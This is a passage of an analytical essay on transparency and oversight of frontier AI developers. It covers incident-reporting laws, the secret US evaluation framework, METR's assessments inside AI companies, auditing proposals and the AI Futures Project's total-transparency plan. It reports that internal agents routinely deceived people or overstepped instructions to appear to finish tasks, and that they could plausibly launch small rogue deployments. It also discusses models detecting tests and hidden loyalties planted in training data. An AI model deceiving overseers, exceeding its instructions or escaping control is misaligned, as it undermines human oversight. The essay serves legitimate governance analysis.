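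The high threshold helps avoid overwhelming officials with minor reports, but it makes learning from near misses harder. An agent that escapes without hurting anyone provides early evidence of a problem that could later cause a disaster. California's 15-day deadline also has a weakness, because it runs from when the company discovers the incident, which gives a company that monitors its models poorly longer to report.

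OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, also concludes that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. People with the expertise to verify companies' claims often move between AI companies and the bodies that oversee them. Since working on the report, one contributor has joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another contributor has joined the state office that receives the incident reports.

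California took action against OpenAI even though the reporting rule did not apply. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on the company in late September, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued OpenAI in November, and his central accusation is that a lack of safeguards led to the hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). The lawsuit concerns OpenAI's conduct more than its disclosures, and the investigation began only after the hack had become public.

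The European code would probably have treated the hack as a serious cybersecurity breach, which signatories must report within five days of learning that their model was involved. But the code may not cover a model still in testing. *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*, published by The Next Web in October 2026, reported that some lawyers thought a research exemption put such testing outside the act. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

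### What stays inside the company

Suppose three members of a developer's safety committee think the tests of a new model are good enough, but two want another month because the model seemed to detect when researchers were testing it. The chief executive sides with the majority and the company releases the model. Under SB 53, the company must publish a report summarising its risk assessments and their results, and the extent to which outside assessors such as METR took part. It does not have to disclose that anyone disagreed, or that the chief executive wanted to launch before a competitor did.

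The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute centered on a discussion of this sort. OpenAI told the public what its Safety Advisory Group had concluded about the model's autonomy, but not whether any member had doubts. One reasonable argument for keeping such meetings private is that open disagreement at the Federal Reserve fell after 1993. Still, the Fed eventually publishes its transcripts, whereas none of the three laws requires an AI developer to publish records of its deliberations, however old.

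Lawsuits have made some of AI developers' internal documents public. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued it in 2024 for allegedly abandoning its charitable mission. In emails from 2017 that the case made public, the founders argued over who would control the company and whether one person might end up with absolute power over advanced AI. In a deposition in October 2025, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, described a 52-page memo he had sent to independent board members before they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. In it, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever had sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, so it might never have become public without the case.

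Litigation is an erratic way to inform the public. These papers became public two to eight years after the events because a billionaire with a rival AI company had a grievance and could afford to sue. They dealt mostly with money, control and personal trust because the case was about those issues. Another lawsuit could reveal more about safety. In June 2026 Florida accused OpenAI of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. If the case goes far enough, Florida may obtain the warnings, though a court could keep them sealed.

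Employees can reveal problems sooner. In 2024 Kokotajlo told *The New York Times* that Microsoft had tested a search engine using an early version of GPT-4 in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it. Neither company had disclosed the lapse in its published documents. The same year, Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that departing OpenAI staff risked losing equity they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped the practice, which shows that publicity can work quickly when a company depends on attracting staff.

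SB 53 protects employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not those who go to a newspaper. It applies only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another role who discovers a problem must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of lawbreaking but not necessarily of dangers that are still legal. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments.

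The protection is fairly strong for the employees it covers. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for complaints and tell each person who uses it, every month, what they have done about the complaint. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The RAISE Act has no comparable section.

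### The government's unpublished framework

The US government has kept its own rules for reviewing AI models secret. The White House said it had met its deadline of 1 August 2026 for finishing a voluntary framework for examining advanced models before their release. According to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

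Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the group's account of the case, argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products, without any legal basis. Allen is writing for the plaintiff, and the government calls the framework voluntary, but outsiders can't tell how voluntary it is without reading it.

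The government soon produced 132 pages. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly". Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework's text and legal basis, the list of "trusted partners" and the terms on which companies join a related clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration had declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the group.

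Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's letter of 30 October. The government found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld them all. The framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. Another seven pages are a draft executive order, which the government identified as the record covering its legal authority. The other 46 pages are mostly emails telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a model before its release. The government cited national security, confidential business information and the privacy of its internal advice, among other grounds.

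Some of these grounds are plausible. The list of trusted partners comes from companies' confidential customer lists, and a hostile state might want to know who has early access to a powerful model. The case for withholding all seven pages of the framework is weaker. Kant's test allows secrecy for particular acts but not for the rules behind them, and the framework is presumably much closer to a rule. If it also describes sensitive tests, officials could black out those passages, but they said no part of any record could reasonably be separated and released.

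The lawsuit did produce an index that gives each withheld record's date, length and reason for secrecy, and a judge can now examine those reasons. But the index does not show what the government requires of a model, so readers of a system card cannot tell whether the model passed a demanding review or a cursory one.

Congress could settle some of this by law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside the companies. Officials would get much more information than they do now, but the public would see the results only if the law or the regulator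 required companies or officials to publish them. None of the proposals would override stronger state laws, so developers would still have to publish the frameworks and model reports that California requires.

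## Outside assessors inside AI companies

California's SB 53 requires AI developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but doesn't require them to let any in. Assessors enter by invitation, on terms the company largely controls. The best-documented case is METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. In 2026 it published two major assessments of what was happening inside the leading developers, both drawing on evidence the public has not seen.

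### The Frontier Risk Report

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine the AI agents they were using internally. SB 53 doesn't require companies to report publicly on such agents. METR wanted to know whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

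Each company answered a questionnaire about what its best internal models could do, how it used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. It also gave METR access to those models, including the reasoning they write out before they answer. METR ran its own tests, including eight open-ended challenges, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). It also used the results of a separate exercise in which one of its researchers spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the systems that monitor the company's agents.

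METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public information METR could disclose. Finally, METR wrote a public report on all four. The companies saw a draft a week before publication and could comment on it, but they had no right to approve or block the report. Some earlier agreements had required METR to submit its findings for approval.

METR concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. It found that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a company determined to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. "Motive" is a strong word for what it found, which was that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions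 to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

METR let any company withdraw silently at any point before the company had approved the release of its information. The four named companies stayed to the end, but readers can't tell whether a fifth began and dropped out. If six companies had joined and the two with the worst results had left, the report could have been accurate about the other four and still made the industry look safer than it was. Nothing suggests that this happened, but Brazilian mayors whose towns were drawn in the audit lottery could not withdraw.

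METR also stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted this in the text. This tells readers more than an ordinary redaction, which leaves them guessing whether the missing passage was a detail or the main point. But METR decided what counted as important, and it set the bar high. It did not flag the companies' removal of several interesting details that supported its main claims. Those removals would make METR's case look weaker than it was, so they give no reason to think that METR overstated its conclusions.

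Other choices favoured the companies more clearly. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim if it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, so a regulator would have had trouble telling which of the four was least careful. METR said that it depends on good working relationships with the companies, and that this influenced both the silent exit and how hard it resisted redactions.

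### Asking about unlocked doors

The METR staff member who ran the process later described it as restrictive. METR had to justify each question in advance by showing an obvious connection to the risk that an AI system would pursue the wrong goals, so it had to plan its argument about risk before seeing the evidence. It could ask whether a company's models reasoned in a form that people cannot read, and all four companies said that theirs did not. The process left no room for open requests such as "describe your training process in detail", which might have revealed a danger nobody at METR had thought of. A friend compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

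Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers before METR received them. Because the companies could still redact what they had shared, only a very small group at METR could discuss the full evidence for months. METR (2026) describes a confidentiality policy with six levels. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name. The researcher who tested Anthropic's monitoring could not tell his manager how the test was going.

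When METR could consult more people, they raised considerations that the small group had not. Secrecy had hindered the assessors, whereas most arguments about secrecy, including those over the Federal Reserve's transcripts, concern its effect on the people under scrutiny.

The staff member was arguing for much more openness, and so had a reason to stress these problems. But they were also admitting problems in their own project, which makes the account easier to believe. METR's tests made up for some of the questionnaire's weakness. For example, METR measured how well models performed without writing out their reasoning, which partly checked what the companies had said about how the models work.

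### An estimate without most of its evidence

In its second assessment, METR estimated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which a program or another AI model can grade. METR guessed that AI's contribution to research accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

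Anthropic let METR publish these conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic describes the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

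Readers can examine the benchmark figures. Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' scores on many tests. METR calculated that Anthropic's scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR also showed how much this depends on the method. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1, which is barely an acceleration, to 2.9. Including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

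Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, which gives sceptics some support. That reading fails once the scores of its unreleased models are included, but outsiders can't test those models themselves.

Readers of the public version can check even less of the reasoning about causes. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR said it could confidently rule out growth in training compute as the explanation. But Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit, along with its analysis of what might slow progress down. Cotra (2026) works at METR but also had to rely on the public version for *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research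 right now*.

Cotra's post shows how much can depend on a number that readers can't fully check. Researchers' labour is only one input to better algorithms, which are only one input to better models. In Cotra's simple model, doubling the overall rate of progress requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Labour must then speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times, and perhaps ten times after allowing for new ideas getting harder to find. If overall progress has really sped up by a factor of only 1.3, the same reasoning implies a much smaller speedup in labour.

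Mowshowitz infers that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. That may be right, but METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to put it together. The team also disagreed among themselves. METR's estimate deserves weight because it saw far more evidence than its readers did, but the hidden evidence may not all support the same conclusion.

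Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since METR had seen detailed data on how the company trains its models. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Evidence of rapid progress might attract investors and alarm regulators, so it's hard to guess whether self-interested redactions would have made progress look faster or slower in the published report.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

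Anthropic wrote in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR was able to read. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

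The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety framework sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress, whether observed or expected, if AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low. But it said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, and that the public report had understated the acceleration overall.

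In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it might "imminently" meet the threshold for dramatic acceleration. On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The first filing came before the review, so the timing doesn't show that the review changed Anthropic's mind.

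The Midas Project caught an apparent breach at OpenAI by comparing two public documents, but that method would not have worked here. Anthropic's public statement was literally true of the figure METR calculated, since 1.97 is less than two. Exposing the problem required someone who had read both versions and was free to publish the comparison. This seems to me the clearest benefit of outside access so far.

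METR had already criticized Anthropic on this subject in May, when it judged that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026). Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

### The case for auditing

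In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for making such arrangements more like financial auditing. They say transparency alone cannot justify trust in frontier developers, because companies have good reason to keep many details of their safety and security confidential, and outsiders would often need an expert to interpret the details anyway. They also argue against relying on companies "checking their own homework", which has worked badly in other industries. They propose that independent experts study the private evidence and publish conclusions that others can rely on.

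Outside auditors would check a company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, regulations and industry best practice. They would look at the whole organisation, including how it uses models internally and makes decisions about safety. An auditor with access to governance records could learn, for example, that two members of a safety committee had opposed a model's release, a fact the company would not have to publish. The board, the executives and in some cases a regulator would get the full report, while the public might get a summary or a redacted version.

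Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, so that readers know how much to trust an audit. The first matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. They want the leading developers to reach the second level soon, which would give auditors wider access and make them less reliant on the company's word. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and the third and fourth are not yet feasible. An audit today could therefore catch carelessness or a misleading summary, but a company determined to deceive its auditors might succeed.

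Three of the paper's authors work at METR, and others belong to organisations that also assess AI systems, so some of them stand to gain if audits become normal. This is a reason to take objections from within the field seriously, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

Cotra (2026) raises one such objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that talk of auditing is premature. A financial auditor can check accounts against accounting rules, but there is no agreed way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies' claims about it are mostly too vague to verify. Cotra wants assessors to investigate more like scientists and publish as much of their evidence as possible. Competitors could then copy safety methods that work, scientists outside the companies could disagree with the assessors, and everyone could see which assessors were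 competent.

The two parts of METR's work at Anthropic support different sides of this argument. The August report contained a definite numerical claim, so someone with the private version could check it much as an auditor would. The claim that AI causes 80 per cent of the acceleration is a judgement about ambiguous evidence. An auditor's approval would add little, because readers still could not tell whether another expert would judge the evidence differently.

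### Who pays, and who can refuse

Companies usually pay their own financial auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to please them. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to observe a waiting period when they move to or from the industry. They also want standard terms, so that a company can't shop around for a friendly auditor, and they call for an urgent search for other ways to pay auditors.

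METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though companies give it access to their models and free tokens to run them. METR's *Updates* records about $71 million in new commitments over six months in 2026. Relying on donations avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but a whole profession would be hard to fund that way.

Assessors can depend on AI companies for more than money. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as one of the things an evaluator needs, and its definition includes not relying on the company operationally. METR could not have carried out either of its 2026 assessments without the companies' models and data.

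Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for accountants, and also thinks it has too few staff for the job. METR's critical reviews in May and November are evidence that these ties have not stopped it from publishing criticism. However, the reviews can't show what METR omitted, and it has admitted to leaving some things out.

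The terms for outside assessors have been getting better. METR (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could review and edit METR's September 2026 summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1. In October, six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and model architectures, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. The narrower categories might have allowed more of that evidence to be published, depending on how broadly Anthropic interprets them.

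Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. But those examiners have legal powers, and a bank can't remove them. Gyges points out that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it. Other developers don't have to admit assessors at all.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits of companies that sell them AI, and create a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees company auditors in the United States. This body could revoke a lax auditor's accreditation. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read METR's full assessment. Congress could do this without the company's consent, but it would need staff who could understand the material.

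## The proposal to open all frontier AI research

Outside assessors can examine only what AI companies agree to show them. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Daniel Kokotajlo leads, proposed total research transparency. Frontier AI developers would reveal nearly all their algorithms, code and experiments to the public almost immediately. The main exception would be the model weights, which would stay secret.

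The proposal is part of *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the group offers as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan aims to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until 2040. Otherwise, the group expects it around 2030. The United States and China would agree to slow AI development and regulate it together. Scott Alexander, who worked on the plan, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that chip factories, their customers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections. The chips would eventually carry software that let either country halt them. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo named research transparency as the plan's second principle, after buying time.

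There is no agreement to open all frontier AI research, and many people concerned with national security want to keep it secret. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that the United States should build a data centre with security designed in from the start, while also trying to disrupt rival projects.

Kokotajlo had already argued against secrecy in April 2025, in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He argued that secretly developing AI that matches the best humans at every cognitive task would make it easier to lose control of the AI and easier for a few people to seize power with it. He had once feared that announcing milestones would make rivals race harder, but now thought they would race as hard as they could anyway. He pointed out that the Manhattan Project hid the atomic bomb from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. That is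 a good argument for telling Congress, but the government could have done so without publishing the bomb's design. His proposals at the time were also more modest, and included giving at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models companies were using internally.

### Two kinds of data centre and three databases

The 2026 plan separates the data centres that run finished models from those used for training and experiments. The first kind could receive any request from a customer but send back only the verified output of an approved model, so that nobody could copy the weights over the connection. Each research site would be a campus where several companies owned and ran their own data centres, while American and Chinese auditors and monitoring devices made sure that the companies logged their activities.

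The logs would go into three databases. A secret database would hold the weights, the internal signals a model produces as it runs, and some of the training data and settings. No human, including the company's own researchers, could look inside it. An internal database would hold everything else, including code, prompts and the reasoning that AI systems write out as they work. Only researchers on site could consult it directly, but anyone could request material from it. A public database would record everything that entered or left the site, including those requests and the answers.

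Anyone could also buy computing time there and have the same access as the companies' researchers. Suppose a university team doubts a company's claim that its new model does not deceive users. In 2026 the team can query the finished model and read the system card. Under the plan, it could also test versions saved at different stages of training, find out when any deceptive answers first appeared, and use an AI to search the code for a cause.

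### One megabyte a second

The plan limits outgoing information to about 1 megabyte a second to protect the weights. At that rate, a model with 1 terabyte of weights, for example, would take about 11.6 days to send if nothing else used the channel. A thief who disguised the weights as research data and got a tenth of the channel would need nearly four months.

A foreign government might be willing to wait that long, so the limit is only one layer of protection. The secret database is another, and because the site would publish a copy of everything it sent out, outsiders might notice a suspicious stream of data. The separate connection that carries finished weights to the customer data centres has to be fast because the files are so large, so the limit does not protect it and it needs its own security.

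The limit also restricts what the public can learn. At 1 megabyte a second, about 86 gigabytes could leave each day, which is plenty for code and reports but may be a small fraction of what a large number of AI agents write. The plan would auction space on the channel, so bidders would decide what came out first, although everyone could then read it for free. A company might buy space to delay the release of an embarrassing file, at least until someone outbid it.

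### Four options

The AI Futures Project compared its proposal with three alternatives and guessed how much algorithmic progress would leak under each option that allows research to continue.

| | What may leave the research site | Share of algorithmic progress leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly everything except weights, much of the training data and a few other secrets | 67% |
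| Filtered transparency | Auditors' reports, with redactions; weights going to customer data centres; the researchers themselves | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Weights going to customer data centres | 14% |
| Ban on large-scale AI research | No new methods to leak | No estimate |

Even total transparency would not leak everything, because some progress comes from better training data, which is harder to pass on than a new design. The group calls the figures very rough and says its members are not security experts. If the figures are about right, redacting reports does fairly little for secrecy, because researchers still remember what they worked on when they go home. Algorithmic security would mean keeping researchers and auditors on site and preventing them from communicating with anyone outside. Governments and the public would then have to trust the auditors almost completely.

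The percentages also leave out timing. A method that leaks after three years counts the same as one published on the day of its discovery, but a rival would much rather have it on the first day. Filtered transparency may therefore protect secrets better than the 20-point difference implies.

The group chose total transparency because it fears bad regulation more than secret AI projects. Someone who fears secret projects more could accept all the group's estimates and still prefer one of the other options.

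### Who could check a safety claim

Under the agreement, regulators would have to decide which capabilities are too dangerous to develop and which training methods to ban. At present, the only experts with the latest evidence work for the companies the government would regulate. If that evidence were public, academics and rival companies could look for errors in a developer's safety case, its structured argument that its model is safe. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* suggests that improving these decisions might be worth giving up several years of the slowdown.

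This is the most convincing part of the argument, and METR's experience with redaction supports it. The material would also have more expert readers than Audrey Tang's transcripts, because every AI company would want to study its competitors' code. But a company that reads code to copy it may not be looking for dangers. The group also admits that rivals would still be biased against rules that restrict the whole industry.

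Researchers disagree about whether code is the most useful thing to open. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the group's reply to a critic who works at an AI company, argues that people can audit training code and data much more easily than weights, which nobody can yet interpret well. One reader said they would rather have the weights, because researchers have more techniques for examining them. A co-author then acknowledged that most of the training data would be in the secret database, which only AI systems could inspect. Outsiders could still learn a good deal by experimenting on the model, but they could not fully audit how a company had made it.

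### Would companies stop racing?

AI companies compete partly through algorithmic secrets, unpublished methods that make models cheaper to train or more capable. These methods are worth less to a company if everyone can use them at once. *Peter Jordan's quick takes* similarly argues that if security were so weak that anyone could steal any model, nobody would have much reason to pay for training one.

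The group's example is the reasoning that models write out in words, which people can check for signs of trouble. A model might work better if it reasoned in a form that people cannot read. Many researchers would regret losing the ability to check the reasoning, but each company has a reason to explore unreadable forms in case a competitor does. With total transparency, a company would see whether any competitor had started, and would have to share whatever it gained by going first.

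The critic Séb Krier objects that compulsory disclosure would discourage companies from discovering new methods. The AI Futures Project agrees and calls this "a feature, not a bug". The drug company that petitioned the FDA raised a similar objection. Fewer new drugs would harm patients, but the AI Futures Project wants fewer new algorithms because nobody can withdraw an algorithm once it has spread.

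Openness might discourage research less than the group hopes. Readers of the plan pointed out that a company could still profit from being first, or could concentrate on methods that work only with its own data or hardware. The group would welcome a shift to such methods because covert projects would find them harder to copy, but outsiders might also find them harder to study.

Publication can also speed up research. Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on it. One reader therefore wanted governments to restrict publication and let only researchers with security clearance see advanced work. Total transparency would make each discovery less profitable but let everyone build on it, and nobody has tested which effect would be stronger in frontier AI. Under the plan, the two governments would also limit algorithmic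 progress directly, so it doesn't rely on incentives alone.

### Cheating and hidden loyalties

A company that wanted to hide a forbidden training run from a few overworked auditors could try to learn what they usually checked. It would find it much harder to predict what thousands of strangers might do with the logs. Brazil's audit lottery left mayors similarly unsure whether auditors would come.

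But the public could examine only what the monitoring devices recorded. A false log could look as normal online as the fake receipts that Brazil's auditors found. The agreement would still need inspectors who could check the machines, though public scrutiny would help them.

The logs would also reveal more about research than about management. They would show the test results that worried members of a safety committee, but not necessarily why the chief executive overruled them. Researchers could also move their frankest conversations away from the logged computers, as some US agencies moved discussions out of open meetings after the Sunshine Act.

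The group also worries that a company or government could secretly train a model to serve its own interests. For example, a parliament might rely on an AI for legal advice without knowing that the developer had trained it to favour the developer's allies. Total transparency would leave a public record of each step in training, and the group thinks this would practically end the danger unless the American and Chinese governments colluded.

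That seems too confident, given how much training data would stay secret. Someone could plant the loyalty in the data, and the public would need AI systems to find it. If the same company had made those systems, they might have the same loyalty. Still, outsiders could run experiments at every stage of training, so the loyalty would be much harder to hide than it is now.

Openness could also help people judge regulators. The US government can already use export controls to block a model without publishing its evidence. If that evidence were public, a court could better tell whether officials had responded to a real danger or punished a company they disliked.

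### What governments could see

Krier thinks the plan would give governments dangerous powers despite its openness. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, welcomes more public knowledge of how companies train AI. But it objects that, to enforce the agreement, governments would have physical access to the data centres that answer people's questions and could read almost anything that passed through them.

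The plan allows some private use, in which the data centre keeps no record of a conversation. According to the essay, it would limit fully private use to the computing power of 100,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, and other use to that of 100 billion. At those limits, about one-millionth of the computing power would be for fully private use. The group replied that the plan would still work with much more private use, and that surveillance would be worse if only a few companies and countries controlled the best AI. That may be true, but the plan's measures to stop the two countries from spying on their own citizens are much weaker than its detailed measures to stop them from cheating each other.

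### Costs the group admits

The group concedes that companies might stage safety research for show. A company can now test a model for bad behaviour in private and decide later whether to publish the results. If everyone could see the results immediately, the company might avoid the tests most likely to embarrass it, which would be a conformity effect. Outsiders could run the missing tests, but only if they thought of them and could afford the computing time.

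The group also expects opposition from the leading AI companies and much of the US executive branch. The companies would lose valuable intellectual property, and a geopolitical rival would see American research. Krier warns that the plan would weaken property rights. The group accepts that transparency and the slowdown together would sharply reduce AI companies' profits in the short run.

### Help for secret projects

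Published methods would also reach anyone developing AI in breach of the agreement. In the group's scenario, a covert Chinese project has the computing power of about 500,000 H100s. That is about 1/200 of the computing power used for legal AI research at the start of 2029, when the world has the equivalent of about 200 million H100s and uses roughly half of them for AI research. In a comment on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz's round-up of the debate, a member of the group estimated a chance of around 10 per cent that such a project would develop AI that surpasses top human experts before 2040 without being detected.

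That estimate comes from the group's own model and assumes that progress will keep requiring enormous amounts of computing power. If someone discovered a way to train very capable AI with little computing power, every covert project would learn of it at once under transparency. People might also use the method to improve models whose weights anyone can already download.

Krier cites research by Epoch AI suggesting that algorithms have become less important relative to computing power since about 2018. If so, publishing algorithms would help a covert project less, but it would also do less to help smaller companies catch up, which is one of the group's main reasons for publishing.

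Sharing new methods only with cleared American and Chinese researchers would avoid some of these leaks. But another reader noted that both governments would then know the methods and could secretly run powerful AI themselves. The public would also be less able to judge whether the research was safe.

### An agreement that does not exist

One author wrote that total transparency is "NOT a load bearing part of Plan A" and that looser arrangements, such as filtered transparency, would also be compatible with the plan. Total transparency, however, depends on the US–China agreement, because if the United States opened its research alone, China would learn American methods without having to reveal its own.

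The group tests its policy by writing it out as a detailed story, a method it calls "scenario scrutiny", according to Lawfare. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a story cannot test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. America and China may both fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who keeps the lead and who gets access to the research. Mowshowitz reports a similar objection, that China will not agree to stay behind and America will insist on staying ahead. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and expresses doubt that China will feel threatened enough to accept such intrusive terms.

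The essay also criticizes the plan for having no procedure to settle disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after its release. Because the research is public, experts around the world soon notice. American regulators want to ban the method and Chinese regulators do not, so the US president and Xi Jinping threaten and shout at each other until they agree to a ban. Both leaders know the facts because the research is open, but the result depends on their bargaining power. The group replied that it had left the rules loose on purpose, and that even this would be better than the present situation.

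The author who gave the 10 per cent estimate also thought there was about an even chance that the agreement would collapse or seriously weaken by 2040. If it did, governments could close their laboratories again, but rivals would still know what they had read. Either side could disable the chips, however, so the group wants progress to come mainly from more computing power rather than new algorithms.

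One reader feared that after a collapse, dozens of companies could build superintelligence instead of one or two. The group sees a larger number of capable companies as protection against any one of them taking over. That view is reasonable if the main danger is a dominant developer, but much less so if it is a reckless one. Governments could reduce the risk by starting with filtered transparency and opening more of the research once inspections had worked for a few years, since they cannot take back a method after publishing it.

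The METR staff member who ran the *Frontier Risk Report* would still prefer total transparency, which would let scientists discuss the evidence with anyone from the first day. The staff member thought anything less would make it harder to know whether people can trust AI systems that may soon have great power over them, but expected governments to settle for a more limited system built on outside audits, the kind METR is trying to develop.

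## What cannot safely be published about AI, and who could see it instead

Even the AI Futures Project, which wants nearly all frontier research made public, would keep model weights secret. AI companies would withhold much more. Sixteen of them promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to be open about how they manage severe risks, except where openness would "increase risk" or reveal more commercial secrets than the public benefit justified. They also promised to share the withheld details with trusted parties, such as their home governments.

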